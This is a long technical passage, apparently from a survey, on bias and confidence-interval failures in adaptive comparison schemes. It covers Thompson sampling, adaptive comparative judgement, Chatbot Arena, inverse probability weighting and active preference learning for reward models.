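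Praharaj and Khamaru prove that several rules related to UCB1 are unstable, though UCB1 itself is stable. The unstable rules achieve the best possible worst-case regret by exploring less once they have tested an option many times. The proof does not cover Thompson sampling, and the evidence for that method comes from other work.

In *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025), Halder, Pan and Khamaru simulated Thompson sampling with two options, using 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. When one option was clearly better, the number of tests of each option was similar from run to run. When the two were equal, the first option's share of the tests was spread roughly evenly between 0% and 100%. With that spread, one of the two options would get less than a tenth of the tests in about one run in five. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) had already proved that the share becomes uniformly distributed in a special case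 with yes-or-no results.

This happens because favoring one of two equally good options adds no regret, so the rule doesn't correct an imbalance between them. If one option gets poor early results by chance, Thompson sampling tests it less and its low estimate persists. Halder and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals were too narrow at every confidence level shown, containing the true average less often than they should.

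*Thompson sampling* (Qiyang Han, 2026) proves a result for any fixed number of options. Over a long run, the number of times an option is tested becomes predictable if the option is inferior or uniquely best. If several options tie for best, their shares of the tests remain random however long the run lasts. The errors in the estimates for inferior or uniquely best options approach a normal distribution, while those for tied options approach a different distribution that depends only on how many options tie.

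Exact ties may be rare, but a small difference can have nearly the same effect for a long time. If two options get 5,000 tests each and the noise has standard deviation 1, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.02. A true difference much smaller than that would be hard to detect in 10,000 rounds, so the rule would choose between the options almost as if they were equal. Several of fifty answers from one language model could easily be this close.

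Researchers can repair either the intervals or the selection rule. For example, Yan and Zhong (2026) prove in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* that extra exploration makes Thompson sampling stable even when several options tie.

A Bayesian analyst might question whether a correction is needed. The selection rule uses only earlier choices and its own random draws, so the probability that it picks a given presentation does not depend directly on the unknown strengths and drops out of the posterior. If the prior is right and raters follow the model, 95% posterior ranges contain the true value 95% of the time on average, even under adaptive selection.

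The guarantee is an average over all the cases that the prior allows, so it can fail in a particular case. In the A, B and C example, if the analyst gives A's win rate a flat prior, A's estimate is 1/3 if it loses at once, 3/4 if it wins twice and 1/2 if it wins and then loses. The expected estimate is 0.479, so the prior reduces the bias but does not remove it. A prior that spreads probability smoothly over possible strengths gives exact ties a probability of zero. Ranges that are too narrow for tied options therefore do not contradict the guarantee, but they are still a problem for a developer whose best answers are equally good.

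### Inflated reliability in the judging of school work

Examiners encountered a related form of false confidence when they began using adaptive comparisons to assess students. In adaptive comparative judgement, a judge reads two pieces of work and picks the better one. Software turns the choices into scores and increasingly pairs pieces with similar current scores.

Supporters of the method have reported very high reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 essays on physical geography and reported a reliability of 0.97. A common way to calculate such a figure is

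$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

where *V* is the variance of the estimated scores and *E* is the average squared standard error. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that nearly all the variation comes from real differences in quality. The calculation treats the pairs as if nobody had used earlier results to choose them.

Four equally good essays show what can go wrong. Suppose the judges choose by tossing coins, so the true reliability is zero. In the first round, A meets B and C meets D. The second round either follows a fixed schedule, in which A meets C and B meets D, or pairs the two winners and the two losers. If the analyst fits each win as a gap of one point, by least squares, the averages over all possible results are:

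| Second round | Variance of scores | Average squared standard error | Calculated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Winners meet and losers meet | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

With the fixed schedule, chance wins and losses cancel out in one case out of eight, and all four essays finish with equal scores. When winners meet winners, one essay always finishes with two wins and another with two losses. This spreads the scores further apart, but the standard errors stay the same, so the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

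Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, drew attention to this inflation in 2015. He and Sylvia Vitello then examined it with real essays in a study published in 2019. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) describes the design. The study used 150 pieces of writing, each about 500 words long, from a 2014 paper for the GCSE, an exam usually taken at 16. One group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, and a separate group judged random pairs of the same essays.

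Bramley and Vitello concluded that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure. The two exercises used the same essays, so differences in the students' work cannot explain a gap between their results. However, the examiners were different, and one group may have been more consistent than the other. The comparison is therefore stronger when combined with calculations in which the true reliability is known.

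Supporters have accepted at least part of the criticism. Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes Bramley's investigations as careful and agrees that they identified a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm. RM Compare, which sells software for the method, also credits the criticism with improving its product. The company claims in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that its results are now "both efficient and genuinely reliable," though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

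The ranking of the 564 geography essays may still have been good. Essays by different students usually differ in quality, and when those differences are large, luck adds relatively little to the spread of scores. But the figure of 0.97 cannot show how much luck added. A more direct test is to have a second group of judges compare the same essays independently and see how closely the two sets of scores agree, since the second group is unlikely to repeat the first group's lucky and unlucky results.

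## How to keep rare options covered and correct the estimates

A second group of judges costs as much as the first, so few developers will collect all the comparisons again to check the results. They can spend less by reserving part of the budget for comparisons chosen without regard to earlier results, or by correcting the estimates afterward. Most corrections must be planned in advance because they use information that the selection rule has to record as it runs.

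### Setting aside some comparisons

The developer with 300 choices could use 60 of them for uniformly random pairs, keep the results out of the selection rule and use them only for estimation. Textbook standard errors apply to this reserved sample, however the rule selects the other 240 pairs. But each of the fifty answers appears in it only 2.4 times on average, which is too few to score them individually. The sample works better as a test of the preference model fitted to the other choices. If that model predicts 70% of the reserved choices correctly, the standard error of that figure is about 6 percentage points.

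Nie and colleagues tested a reserve that follows the selection rule. Each time the rule picked an option, they collected two results, using the first to guide later selection and only the second for the estimate. With comparisons, the developer would show each chosen pair to two raters. The average of the second results is unbiased because they never influence how much data an option gets, but half the data is left out of the estimate. In simulations of Thompson sampling with a fixed total number of results, mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, rose by 10% to 30%. This kind of reserve also doesn't improve coverage, since an option that the rule drops gets no further results.

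A uniform warm-up shows every option a minimum number of times before the adaptive rule takes over. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) used one with a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot had six options, combining three speaking speeds with either concise or detailed sentences. It tried each option five times, and Thompson sampling then chose the option for each of the next 450 interactions.

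Five trials give only a rough estimate of an option's success rate. An option that succeeds half the time has a 3% chance of failing all five, and the standard error of its estimated success rate is 22 percentage points. Song and colleagues also ran the robot with uniform sampling, but mostly on holidays, when the visitors were different, so they considered a fair comparison difficult. Their study shows that a warm-up is practical in a public place, but it doesn't show how much a warm-up improves the estimates.

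With fifty answers, a warm-up that shows each one five times would take 125 pairs, or more than 40% of the developer's budget. Showing each one twice would take only 50 pairs, and comparing each answer with its two neighbors in a ring would link them all. But the warm-up adds no more results once it ends, however long the run continues.

A probability floor keeps adding comparisons of rarely shown answers. In each round, the developer could show a uniformly random pair with 20% probability and otherwise follow the adaptive rule. Over 10,000 rounds, the random pairs alone would show each answer 80 times on average, but each pair only 1.6 times. Because a fifth of all rounds go to random pairs indefinitely, total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of its logarithm.

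In *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments*, Sengupta, Khamaru and colleagues (2025) study experiments that assign each person to one of two treatments. They prove that the errors of a suitably weighted estimate approach a normal distribution if neither treatment's assignment probability ever drops below a fixed floor and the probabilities, or the averages of their inverses, converge. The analyst can then calculate valid confidence intervals.

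The designs they analyze adjust the probabilities to keep the two groups similar in size, which Thompson sampling does not do. A low floor can also make the estimates much less precise. Under their variance formula, if half of people would respond to each treatment, independently of the other, giving one treatment with a probability of 5% instead of 50% makes the variance of the estimated difference about 6.7 times as large.

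### The trade-off between regret and estimation error

A floor can also fall over time, so that the rule tests weak options less and less often but never stops testing them. This testing adds regret. In *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) prove that the worst-case error in the estimated difference between two options, multiplied by the square root of the regret, cannot fall below a constant, however long the experiment runs. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much regret.

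They also give a rule that reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. After ruling out an option as the best, it still tests that option at round *t* with probability 1/(*K t*^α), where *K* is the number of options. The developer picks α between 0 and 1. The table shows what this means with two options, if the rule drops the weaker one almost at once:

| α | Tests of the weaker option in 10,000 rounds | Tests in 1,000,000 rounds | Change in the error bound |
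|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 500,000 | falls to a tenth |
| 0.5 | 99 | 999 | falls to about a third |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | none |

In simulations with two very different options and 1,000 rounds, Simchi-Levi and Wang found the same pattern. UCB1-style selection had the lowest regret, and uniform sampling gave the tightest estimates. As α rose, regret fell, but the estimates varied more from run to run.

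*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) extends the analysis to rules that pick a set of options in each round. This is closer to presenting options to a rater, but the feedback consists of rewards for the set or its members, not a rater's choice among them.

Regret matters little to a developer who pays annotators. The main drawback of a random pair is that the same money could have bought a more useful comparison.

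### Stabilizing Thompson sampling

Options that tie for best need a different remedy, because ordinary confidence intervals for them are too narrow under Thompson sampling. Halder and colleagues propose Stable Thompson Sampling, which multiplies each option's posterior variance by a factor γ before every draw. In their main simulation, γ is 4(ln *T*)^0.4, where *T* is the number of rounds, so γ is about 9.7 for 10,000 rounds.

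Wider draws make the rule less sensitive to small chance differences between the options' averages. The option with fewer tests has the wider posterior, so it produces more of the highest draws and catches up. Halder and colleagues prove that if no more than two options tie for best, the tied options end up with equal shares of the tests, and ordinary confidence intervals become valid in long runs. In their simulation of four options, two of them tied, the intervals contained the true averages about as often as they should at every confidence level from 75% to 99%.

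The drawback of the stable version is that it tests inferior options more often. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and an option is 1 point worse than the best, the long-run formula gives about 18 tests of that option in 10,000 rounds under ordinary Thompson sampling and about 179 under the stable version. But a developer who wants to estimate every option may welcome the extra tests.

Yan and Zhong prove that the method works with any number of tied options, and that adding a bonus to each option's average also works. They also show that γ can grow extremely slowly, for example as log log log *T*, so the extra regret can be small in theory. But log log log *T* is still below 1 after a million rounds, so the theorem is little help in choosing γ for a real experiment.

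Another approach leaves Thompson sampling unchanged and builds the intervals from the distribution Han derived for the errors of tied options. All these theorems cover options that return results one at a time, so they do not establish that the same remedies work for a Bradley-Terry-Luce model fitted to pairs.

### Weighting choices by their probability

Inverse probability weighting corrects the estimates after the data are collected. If a pair had a 5% chance of appearing in the round when a rater saw it, the rater's choice gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. Such a pair appears about once in 20 rounds, so the one choice also has to count for the 19 rounds in which the rater saw something else.

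In the form given by Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, the estimate after *T* rounds is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{s_t\,y_t}{e_t}$$

where *s* is 1 if the option or pair appeared in that round and 0 otherwise, *y* is the result, and *e* is the probability of appearing, given everything that had happened before. The formula divides by the total number of rounds, which is fixed, and not by the number of appearances, which depends on luck. This is why the estimate is unbiased.

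The earlier example of three equally good answers can show the correction at work if the selection rule includes some randomness. Suppose A meets B, and then the winner meets C with probability 0.8 and the loser meets C with probability 0.2. Every comparison is a coin toss. A always appears in the first round, so its first result has a weight of 1. Its second result has a weight of 1.25 after a win and 5 after a loss:

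| A's first result | A's second result | Probability | Ordinary win rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Does not appear | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | Loss | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | Win | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Win | Does not appear | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Win | Loss | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win | Win | 20% | 1 | 1.125 |
| **Average** | | | **0.425** | **0.5** |

Weighting removes the bias, but in one run out of twenty it gives an estimate of 250% for A's win rate. The weighted estimate's mean squared error is 0.39, about twice the ordinary win rate's 0.19. Nie and colleagues simulated a rule that picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise tests the option with the best average. In their simulation, weighting raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times its original value.

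The method fails if the selection rule is deterministic. In the original version of the example, the winner always meets C. Every comparison that takes place therefore has a probability of 1, so every weight is 1 and the correction changes nothing. The comparisons that would correct A's unlucky losses have a probability of zero, so they never take place and there are no results to weight.

Wang and colleagues point out that this excludes UCB1, and suggest instead shifting the cutoff of a one-sided test using their bias formula. For one of three tied options after 1,000 rounds, the cutoff for a 5% test moves from −1.64 to −1.82 standard errors. To calculate the shift, the analyst has to know the size of the noise and how many options tie.

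Thompson sampling chooses at random, so each comparison has some probability of being shown. The developer can estimate that probability by repeating the posterior draw many times, without showing anyone the results, and calculating the share of draws that would lead to that comparison. After 10 choices of A and 5 of B in the earlier example, about 5% of draws pair B with C, so a choice between those two would get a weight of about 20. With 1,000 repeated draws, the estimated weight would usually be between 16 and 27. A pair with a probability of one in 10,000 would probably not appear in those draws.

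A floor on each pair's probability limits the weights, but the limit is high when there are many pairs. If 20% of rounds show a random pair from the developer's 1,225, a pair that the adaptive rule never picks has a 0.00016 probability of being shown in each round. A rater's choice on that pair would get a weight of 6,125, so that one choice could outweigh all the other data.

The recorded probabilities also have to match those the system actually used. *An Unbiased Data Collection and Content Exploitation/Exploration Strategy for Personalization* (Hong and Boz, 2016) describes a slice of traffic on Yahoo's French homepage that Yahoo reserved for collecting data. The algorithm draws a click rate for each article from the posterior, picks articles at random with probabilities proportional to the draws, and logs those probabilities. After it replaced a list ordered by time, the share of articles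 seen within 30 minutes rose from 66% to 81%. Clicks and reading time per user also rose, but stayed below those on the regular site.

To save computation, however, Hong and Boz replaced the random picks with a shortcut. They multiplied each draw by a random number between 0 and 1 and showed the articles with the highest products. If one article's draw is twice another's, the original method would rank it above the other 67% of the time, but the shortcut does so 75% of the time. Weights calculated from the original formula would therefore leave some bias.

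### Taming the weights

Large weights also make confidence intervals unreliable. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, two equally good options share the first half of the tests evenly, and whichever looks better gets 90% of the second half. Second-half results for the option that started badly have a weight of 10, compared with 1.1 for the other, so the standard error of its weighted estimate is about twice the other's. Across many runs, the errors follow a mixture of narrow and wide distributions, so extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

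Hadad and colleagues first reduce the variance by using a prediction *m*, calculated from earlier results, for the rounds in which the option did not appear:

$$\text{score}_t = m_t + \frac{s_t}{e_t}\,(y_t - m_t)$$

Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time and has a 5% chance of appearing. Without a prediction, each round's score has a variance of 11.6. With an accurate prediction of 0.6, the variance falls to 4.8. A poor prediction reduces the variance less, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

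They then take a weighted average of these scores, giving less weight to rounds with a low probability. In the simplest version, a round's weight is proportional to the square root of *e*. A result that had a 5% chance of appearing then counts about 4.5 times as much as one that was certain to appear, instead of 20 times as much under equal weighting. A second version, designed for Thompson sampling, uses the current posterior probability that the option is best to predict how often the rule will test it later, and it reduces the influence of unlikely results further. Both versions have a small bias that disappears in long runs.

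The method requires a floor on each option's selection probability that falls more slowly than 1/*t*. Hadad and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with three options and set the floor at (1/3)*t*^−0.7, which guarantees each option about 34 tests on average in 100,000 rounds. Confidence intervals based on the adaptive weights contained the true values about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around simple averages contained them much too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal.

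Simple averages still often had lower mean squared error than weighted ones, especially when the options clearly differed. A developer who only needs a best guess for each option may therefore do better without weights, while one who needs to report a reliable margin of error has a reason to use them.

The adaptive weights also require the developer to fix the number of rounds in advance. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) provides intervals for weighted estimates that stay valid at every round, so the developer can stop at any time. The paper also gives a way to keep the probabilities from becoming too extreme.

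Not every preference model needs weights. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model exactly, its likelihood already accounts for which options each rater saw, and weighting mostly adds noise. Weights are more useful when raters do not follow the model, because weighting ties the fitted scores to a fixed mix of pairs instead of the mix the selection rule produced.

### Accounting for the selection rule in the likelihood

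Nie and colleagues propose a correction that uses the selection rule itself as evidence. If the rule stopped testing an option, the option's early results were probably unlucky, so its estimate should rise. Their conditional likelihood multiplies the usual likelihood by the probability that the rule would have made each of its selections, given the results up to that point:

$$p(\text{results} \mid \text{selections}) \propto p(\text{results}) \prod_t P(\text{selection}_t \mid \text{earlier results})$$

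The omitted constant depends on the unknown averages and has no simple formula, so they maximize the expression with an approximate method based on random sampling. In their tests with Thompson sampling, the correction removed most of the bias and also lowered the mean squared error. The reserved second results described earlier raised it:

| Options | Rounds | Original bias | Bias left after correction | Error after correction | Error with reserved results |
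|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | −0.19 | 19% | 90% | 130% |
| 2 | 32 | −0.17 | 21% | 77% | 110% |
| 5 | 60 | −0.23 | 37% | 85% | 123% |
| 5 | 80 | −0.11 | 29% | 62% | 125% |

The last two columns give mean squared error as a percentage of the original.

The correction probably accounts for only part of these gains. It only works well if the developer adds random noise to the selection rule while collecting the data, and the noise in these tests was large compared with the differences between options. If two options had averages of 1.0 and 0.75, a rule that normally always picks the higher average would pick it only 56% of the time with this noise. The corrected runs therefore covered the options much more evenly than the originals, which would have reduced the bias even without the correction. Nie and colleagues did not report the effect of the noise alone.

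### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena combines an adaptive rule with inverse probability weighting. The rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024 gives each pair of language models a probability proportional to the amount by which one more vote would reduce its standard error:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of votes on pair *a* so far, and σ̂² is the estimated variance. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to appear next as one with 1,000. The rule mainly evens out the uncertainty across pairs. Unlike Thompson sampling, it does not favor winners, so a model that loses by chance is not shown less often because of it.

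Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one over its pair's probability of being chosen, to restore a uniform mix. In their tests, estimating the win rates to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random pairs, 54% more than the 4,400 needed with the adaptive rule. For the models' scores, random pairs took 17,200 votes, only 5% more than the 16,400 needed with the adaptive rule. The difference may be smaller for scores because a model's score draws on votes from all its pairs, so it matters less which pair gets the next vote.

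Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized the site's actual practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They estimated that models from Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had effectively stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

Reweighting can correct for unequal sampling between two active models, provided that their pair still gets enough votes. Retirement is harder to correct for. If one model is retired before another is added, visitors can't compare the two directly, and the site has to infer the difference in their ratings from models that were compared with both. The kinds of questions visitors ask may also have changed in the meantime.

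Singh and colleagues also objected to private testing, in which a company tries several versions of a model on the site before releasing one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each received the same number of votes, the highest score among them would average about two standard errors above the true value. Neither uniform sampling nor reweighting removes this bias from picking a winner, but new votes on the released version would gradually remove it.

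LMArena disputed the paper, saying that the analysis contained factual errors, that companies were free to decide how many models to submit, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. Its reply does not settle how much retired models and private testing have shifted the rankings. As described earlier, the site now uses mostly uniform sampling.

### Wiki surveys

New options can also come from the raters. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes a format in which respondents choose between two ideas at a time and can add their own for later respondents to vote on. The New York City Mayor's Office used a wiki survey to gather proposals for the city's sustainability plan. It started with 25 ideas, and respondents contributed eight of the final ten highest-scoring ideas.

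Under uniform sampling, an idea added halfway through a survey would finish with about half as many votes as one present from the start. The survey software favors pairs with few votes so that new ideas can catch up. Selection depends on how many votes a pair has, not on which idea won, so an early loss does not reduce an idea's chance of appearing again.

This avoids the downward bias that comes from abandoning unlucky options, but it gives poor ideas as many catch-up votes as good ones. The rule suits a city that wants to give every proposal a fair hearing. A developer who only wants the best of fifty answers would use many votes on answers that have already lost several times.

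## Choosing comparisons for the information they give

A low vote count is only a rough guide to which comparison to collect next, because another vote on a rarely shown pair adds little information if results from other pairs already make the outcome clear. Active learning methods estimate how much each possible comparison would improve the model and show raters the most useful ones. Unlike Thompson sampling, they do not favor good options, so they will show the answers ranked 37th and 38th if comparing them would improve the model's predictions enough.

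### Unpredictable raters and uncertain models

A simple measure of usefulness is predictive entropy, which is high when the model cannot predict the rater's choice. If $\bar p$ is the chance that the first option wins, averaged over the posterior, the entropy in bits is

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

This equals 1 when the chances are even and 0 when the outcome is certain.

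But a choice can be hard to predict for two reasons. Raters may really be split down the middle, in which case more data will not make the next choice any easier to predict. Or they may have a clear preference that the developer has not yet discovered. Only the second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, shrinks with more data. Expected information gain isolates it by subtracting the entropy that would remain if the true preferences were known:

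$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - E[H(p)]$$

Here *E* is an average over the posterior. Machine learning researchers often call this score BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement," because it is highest when plausible models make confident predictions that contradict each other.

The table compares the two measures. The first three rows use a separate flat prior for each pair, as double Thompson sampling does:

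| What the developer knows about the pair | Predictive entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 wins each in 1,000 comparisons | 1.00 | 0.0007 |
| 10 wins to 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| No comparisons yet | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Two equally plausible models, one giving the first option a 90% chance and the other 10% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The two options in the pair with 1,000 comparisons are almost certainly about equally likely to win. The pair's entropy is as high as it can be, but the developer would learn almost nothing from one more choice. They would learn nearly 400 times as much from a choice on the untested pair. In the last row, a single win for the first option raises the probability of the first model from 50% to 90%.

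### D-optimal and G-optimal design

Optimal design is an older branch of statistics that measures information without a full posterior. A choice between two options carries *p*(1 − *p*) of Fisher information about the gap between their scores, where *p* is the probability that one of them wins. That is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.09 when one option wins 90% of the time and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. On its own, this number has the same weakness as predictive entropy, because it is highest for a toss-up no matter how often raters have already judged the pair.

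To take earlier comparisons into account, the developer adds up the information from all of them. In the version that Liu and colleagues present, a reward model scores an answer by weighting its features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text. If *z* is the difference between two answers' features, the total information about the weights is the matrix

$$M = \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\, z_t z_t^{\top}$$

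D-optimal design chooses comparisons to maximize the determinant of *M*, which makes the joint confidence region for the weights as small as possible. G-optimal design chooses them to minimize the largest variance of any predicted score gap.

A comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*v*, where *v* is the current variance of that pair's estimated gap. A D-optimal rule that chooses one pair at a time therefore favors pairs with an uncertain outcome and a poorly measured gap. The corresponding shortcut for G-optimal design picks the pair with the largest *v*, regardless of how uncertain the outcome is.

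When estimation errors are roughly normal, the expected information gain is approximately half the logarithm of that multiplier. For a pair with *n* direct comparisons and no links to other options, *p*(1 − *p*)*v* is 1/*n*. After 15 comparisons, the approximation gives 0.047 bits, close to the 0.04 in the table. D-optimal design and expected information gain should therefore often lead to similar pairs, while predictive entropy can lead to very different ones.

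These formulas treat the model as approximately linear around its current estimate. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is when the reward model is a deep network, where even the variance *v* is hard to estimate.

### Close comparisons and the choice of rater

A choice between closely matched options gives the most information about the gap between their scores, but raters answer these comparisons least consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a rater who judges the same pair twice gives the same answer with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 82% when one option has a 90% chance of being chosen and 50% when the chances are even.

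Learning which of two similar answers is better therefore takes many choices. Showing that a gap of 0.2 is above zero, at the usual 95% level, takes about 390 choices, compared with about 9 for a gap of 2. The developer with 300 choices could use them all on one close pair and still not know which answer people prefer.

Some raters are more consistent than others. A common way to model this, which Liu and colleagues review, gives each rater a reliability β and multiplies the score gap by it:

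$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u_i-u_j)}}$$

A high β means that the rater nearly always picks the option with the higher score. With β known, a choice carries β²*p*(1 − *p*) of information about the gap, so the best rater to ask depends on the pair:

| True score gap | Information from a rater with β = 1 | Information from a rater with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

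For evenly matched options, the more reliable rater provides four times as much information. When the gap between the options' scores is 3, that rater picks the better one 99.8% of the time. Those choices confirm which option is better but give little idea of how much better it is. The less reliable rater's occasional mistakes reveal more about the size of the gap. A developer who wants accurate scores should therefore save the most reliable raters for close comparisons.

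Liu and colleagues' dual active learning method uses a D-optimal criterion to choose the pair and the rater together. Many earlier methods assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject, but this one lets reliability vary with the type of prompt, since a programmer may judge code well and medical advice badly.

The developer usually has to estimate β from the same choices. Doubling every β and halving every gap leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can only show how reliable raters are relative to each other. Raters who disagree with the majority because their tastes are unusual may get a low β, as if they were careless. If the method then stops asking them, the comparisons it collects will represent people less well.

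### Concentrating on preferences that are still in doubt

D-optimal and G-optimal designs are both meant to make estimates precise. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong goal when the developer mainly needs to know which answer in each pair is better. An estimated gap of 4 with a margin of error of 3 is imprecise, but it still shows which answer is better. A gap of 0.1 with a margin of 0.5 is more precise, but either answer could be better.

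They study a fixed pool of prompts, each with two answers. The goal is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few choices as possible. Suppose a share λ of the choices goes to each pair. Let *g* be a pair's true score gap, and *v* the variance of its estimate multiplied by the total number of choices. Their objective is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{v_\lambda(z)}{g(z)^2}$$

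G-optimal design would minimize the largest *v* without dividing by *g*². The division directs more of the budget to pairs whose gaps are small compared with their errors, so the objective depends on which pairs are hard in the given problem. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case.

The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm approximates the ideal shares in rounds. After a warm-up based on G-optimal design, it halves a precision target ε in each round and collects enough choices to estimate every undecided gap to within ε. It then removes the pairs whose estimated gaps are larger than ε. When no undecided pairs are left, it shows raters the whole sequence of pairs from these rounds again and fits the final model only to the new choices.

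This repetition roughly doubles the number of comparisons in the main phase. It is needed because the confidence bound in the proof assumes that earlier results did not influence which pairs were selected. Nie and colleagues kept a second set of results for estimation for the same reason.

Zhao and Jun prove that the algorithm meets its goal and that the number of choices is at most ρ\* times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and the approximations. They also prove a lower bound on the number of choices for any method with the same reliability. At 95% reliability, this bound is about 3.3ρ\* if no gap in the pool exceeds 1, but only 0.11ρ\* if gaps can reach 5. The leading term is therefore close to the best possible when all the gaps are modest.

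The other terms can be enormous, however. For one of their simulations, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula requires more than five million choices at 95% reliability, while the practical version they ran used 75. The theorem shows how a problem's difficulty depends on its gaps, but it is little help in estimating how many choices a developer needs to buy.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler, greedy rule. It calculates each pair's remaining uncertainty, which is the margin of error minus the absolute value of the estimated gap, and shows the pair with the largest value. A negative value means the confidence interval excludes zero, so the preference is already clear.

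In the following example, each of the four pairs is the first choice under at least one of the criteria described so far. The margin of error is two standard errors:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Standard error | *p*(1 − *p*) | *p*(1 − *p*) × variance | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up, heavily tested | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| Clear win, hardly tested | 4 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −1.0 |
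| Probable win, hardly tested | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| Close contest, lightly tested | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.1 |

Predictive entropy and *p*(1 − *p*) pick the toss-up. The shortcut for G-optimal design picks the clear win because that comparison has the largest standard error. D-optimal design and expected information gain both pick the probable win, and the greedy rule picks the close contest.

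The greedy rule's advantage can be large when most pairs are easy. Zhao and Jun consider *d* pairs with no features in common, all with a gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. A rule based only on the width of the intervals keeps testing every pair until it has resolved the hardest one, which takes on the order of *d*/ε² choices. The greedy rule drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the width-based rule needs 10,000 choices and the greedy rule 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

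This approach handles very close pairs poorly. If raters are evenly split, the interval for that pair will nearly always include zero, so the greedy rule can keep returning to it. Mispredicting such a pair does no harm, because people like both answers equally, but counting correct predictions gives that mistake the same weight as preferring a terrible answer to an excellent one.

**Results.** The main experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a collection of human choices between language models' answers. Zhao and Jun kept the language model that supplied the features fixed and trained only a linear reward model on top of it, adding 50 choices at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than all five alternatives:

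- random selection
- picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap
- taking the first pair whose lower confidence bound falls below a threshold
- picking the pair with the widest interval
- D-optimal design

D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap lagged at first and later came close to the greedy rule. This fits the formula for remaining uncertainty, which combines interval width and gap size. But the dataset has only one recorded choice for each pair, so the experiment could not test the effect of selecting the same close pair repeatedly.

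Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and the greedy rule did better than every alternative under both, at all three labeling budgets. The smaller differences were against D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. No people judged these answers, and Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects a language model trained on it.

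In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, the practical version of the round-based algorithm settled more pairs than any alternative after about 10,000 choices and again after 20,000. Picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than the other methods. The hard pairs all had similar features, so concentrating on them left the estimates for many of the easy pairs uncertain. However, a pair counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded its estimated error. This criterion is close to what the algorithm is designed to achieve, and it does not directly measure whether the predictions were correct.

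### Sampling pairs in proportion to their uncertainty

Roy and colleagues instead study how to choose the language model that should answer each type of prompt when the developer has a fixed number of comparisons. They measure success by simple regret, averaged over prompts.

Their rule estimates each pair's win probability for the current prompt and shows the pair with probability

$$P(a,b) = \frac{\hat p_{ab}(1-\hat p_{ab})}{\sum_{i<j} \hat p_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})}$$

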